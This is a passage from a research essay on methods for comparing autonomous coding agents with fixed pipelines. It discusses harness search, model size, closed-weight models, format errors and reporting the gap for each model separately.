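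All of these harnesses were still agents, because GPT-5.5 had instructions not to change the outer agent loop. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to coding, again with agents, by alternating between searching for better harnesses and training the model with reinforcement learning. To evaluate a bounded system, researchers could run the same process twice. One search would keep the loop in which the model chooses each action, and the other would keep a fixed sequence of steps and change only the prompts, tools and checks within it. Both would get the same tasks, number of proposed changes and training.

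Chen and colleagues tested only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether fit matters as much for far larger ones. A small model may depend more on its harness for structure. If it does, a study with small models could overstate both the value of a pipeline and the need to train the model for it.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't retrain most leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for this and argue that models open to fine-tuning have scientific value. Some providers offer limited fine-tuning, but customers start from finished weights and can't see what those weights were trained on.

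Researchers without access to the weights can still make sure that neither configuration loses points to its format. They can give both configurations the edit format the model knows best, return a clear error after a malformed response, allow the same number of retries, and count the failures that remain. Fixing the format and rerunning the failed tasks is better than excluding them, because a model may make more format errors on harder tasks.

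Researchers can also adapt the harness to the model. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic process in which a model finds failures in its own harness, proposes small changes and keeps those that pass tests for new faults. Researchers could run this process for the same number of rounds on an agent and a pipeline. It can't give the model skills it lacks, but it can remove avoidable mismatches between the model and the harness without changing any weights.

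Testing several models with different training histories gives some idea of how much the result depends on training. In Moonshot's comparison, for example, switching from Qwen3-235B to GPT-4.1 shifted the gap between agent and pipeline by 18.8 points in the agent's favour, though the two models differed in more than their agent training. A good selection would include models with little agent training and at least one trained for a pipeline, such as Kimi-Dev. Models trained across many harnesses would help show whether one agent harness had an unfair advantage, but not whether agents in general did.

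Researchers should then report the gap for each model and how much the gaps differ, rather than one average loss from giving up autonomy. A gap measured on a single closed model is still useful to a customer deciding how to use that model.

The developers of closed models have the checkpoints from before and after agent training, the training tasks and the computing power, so they could run the whole protocol privately and publish only the table of scores.
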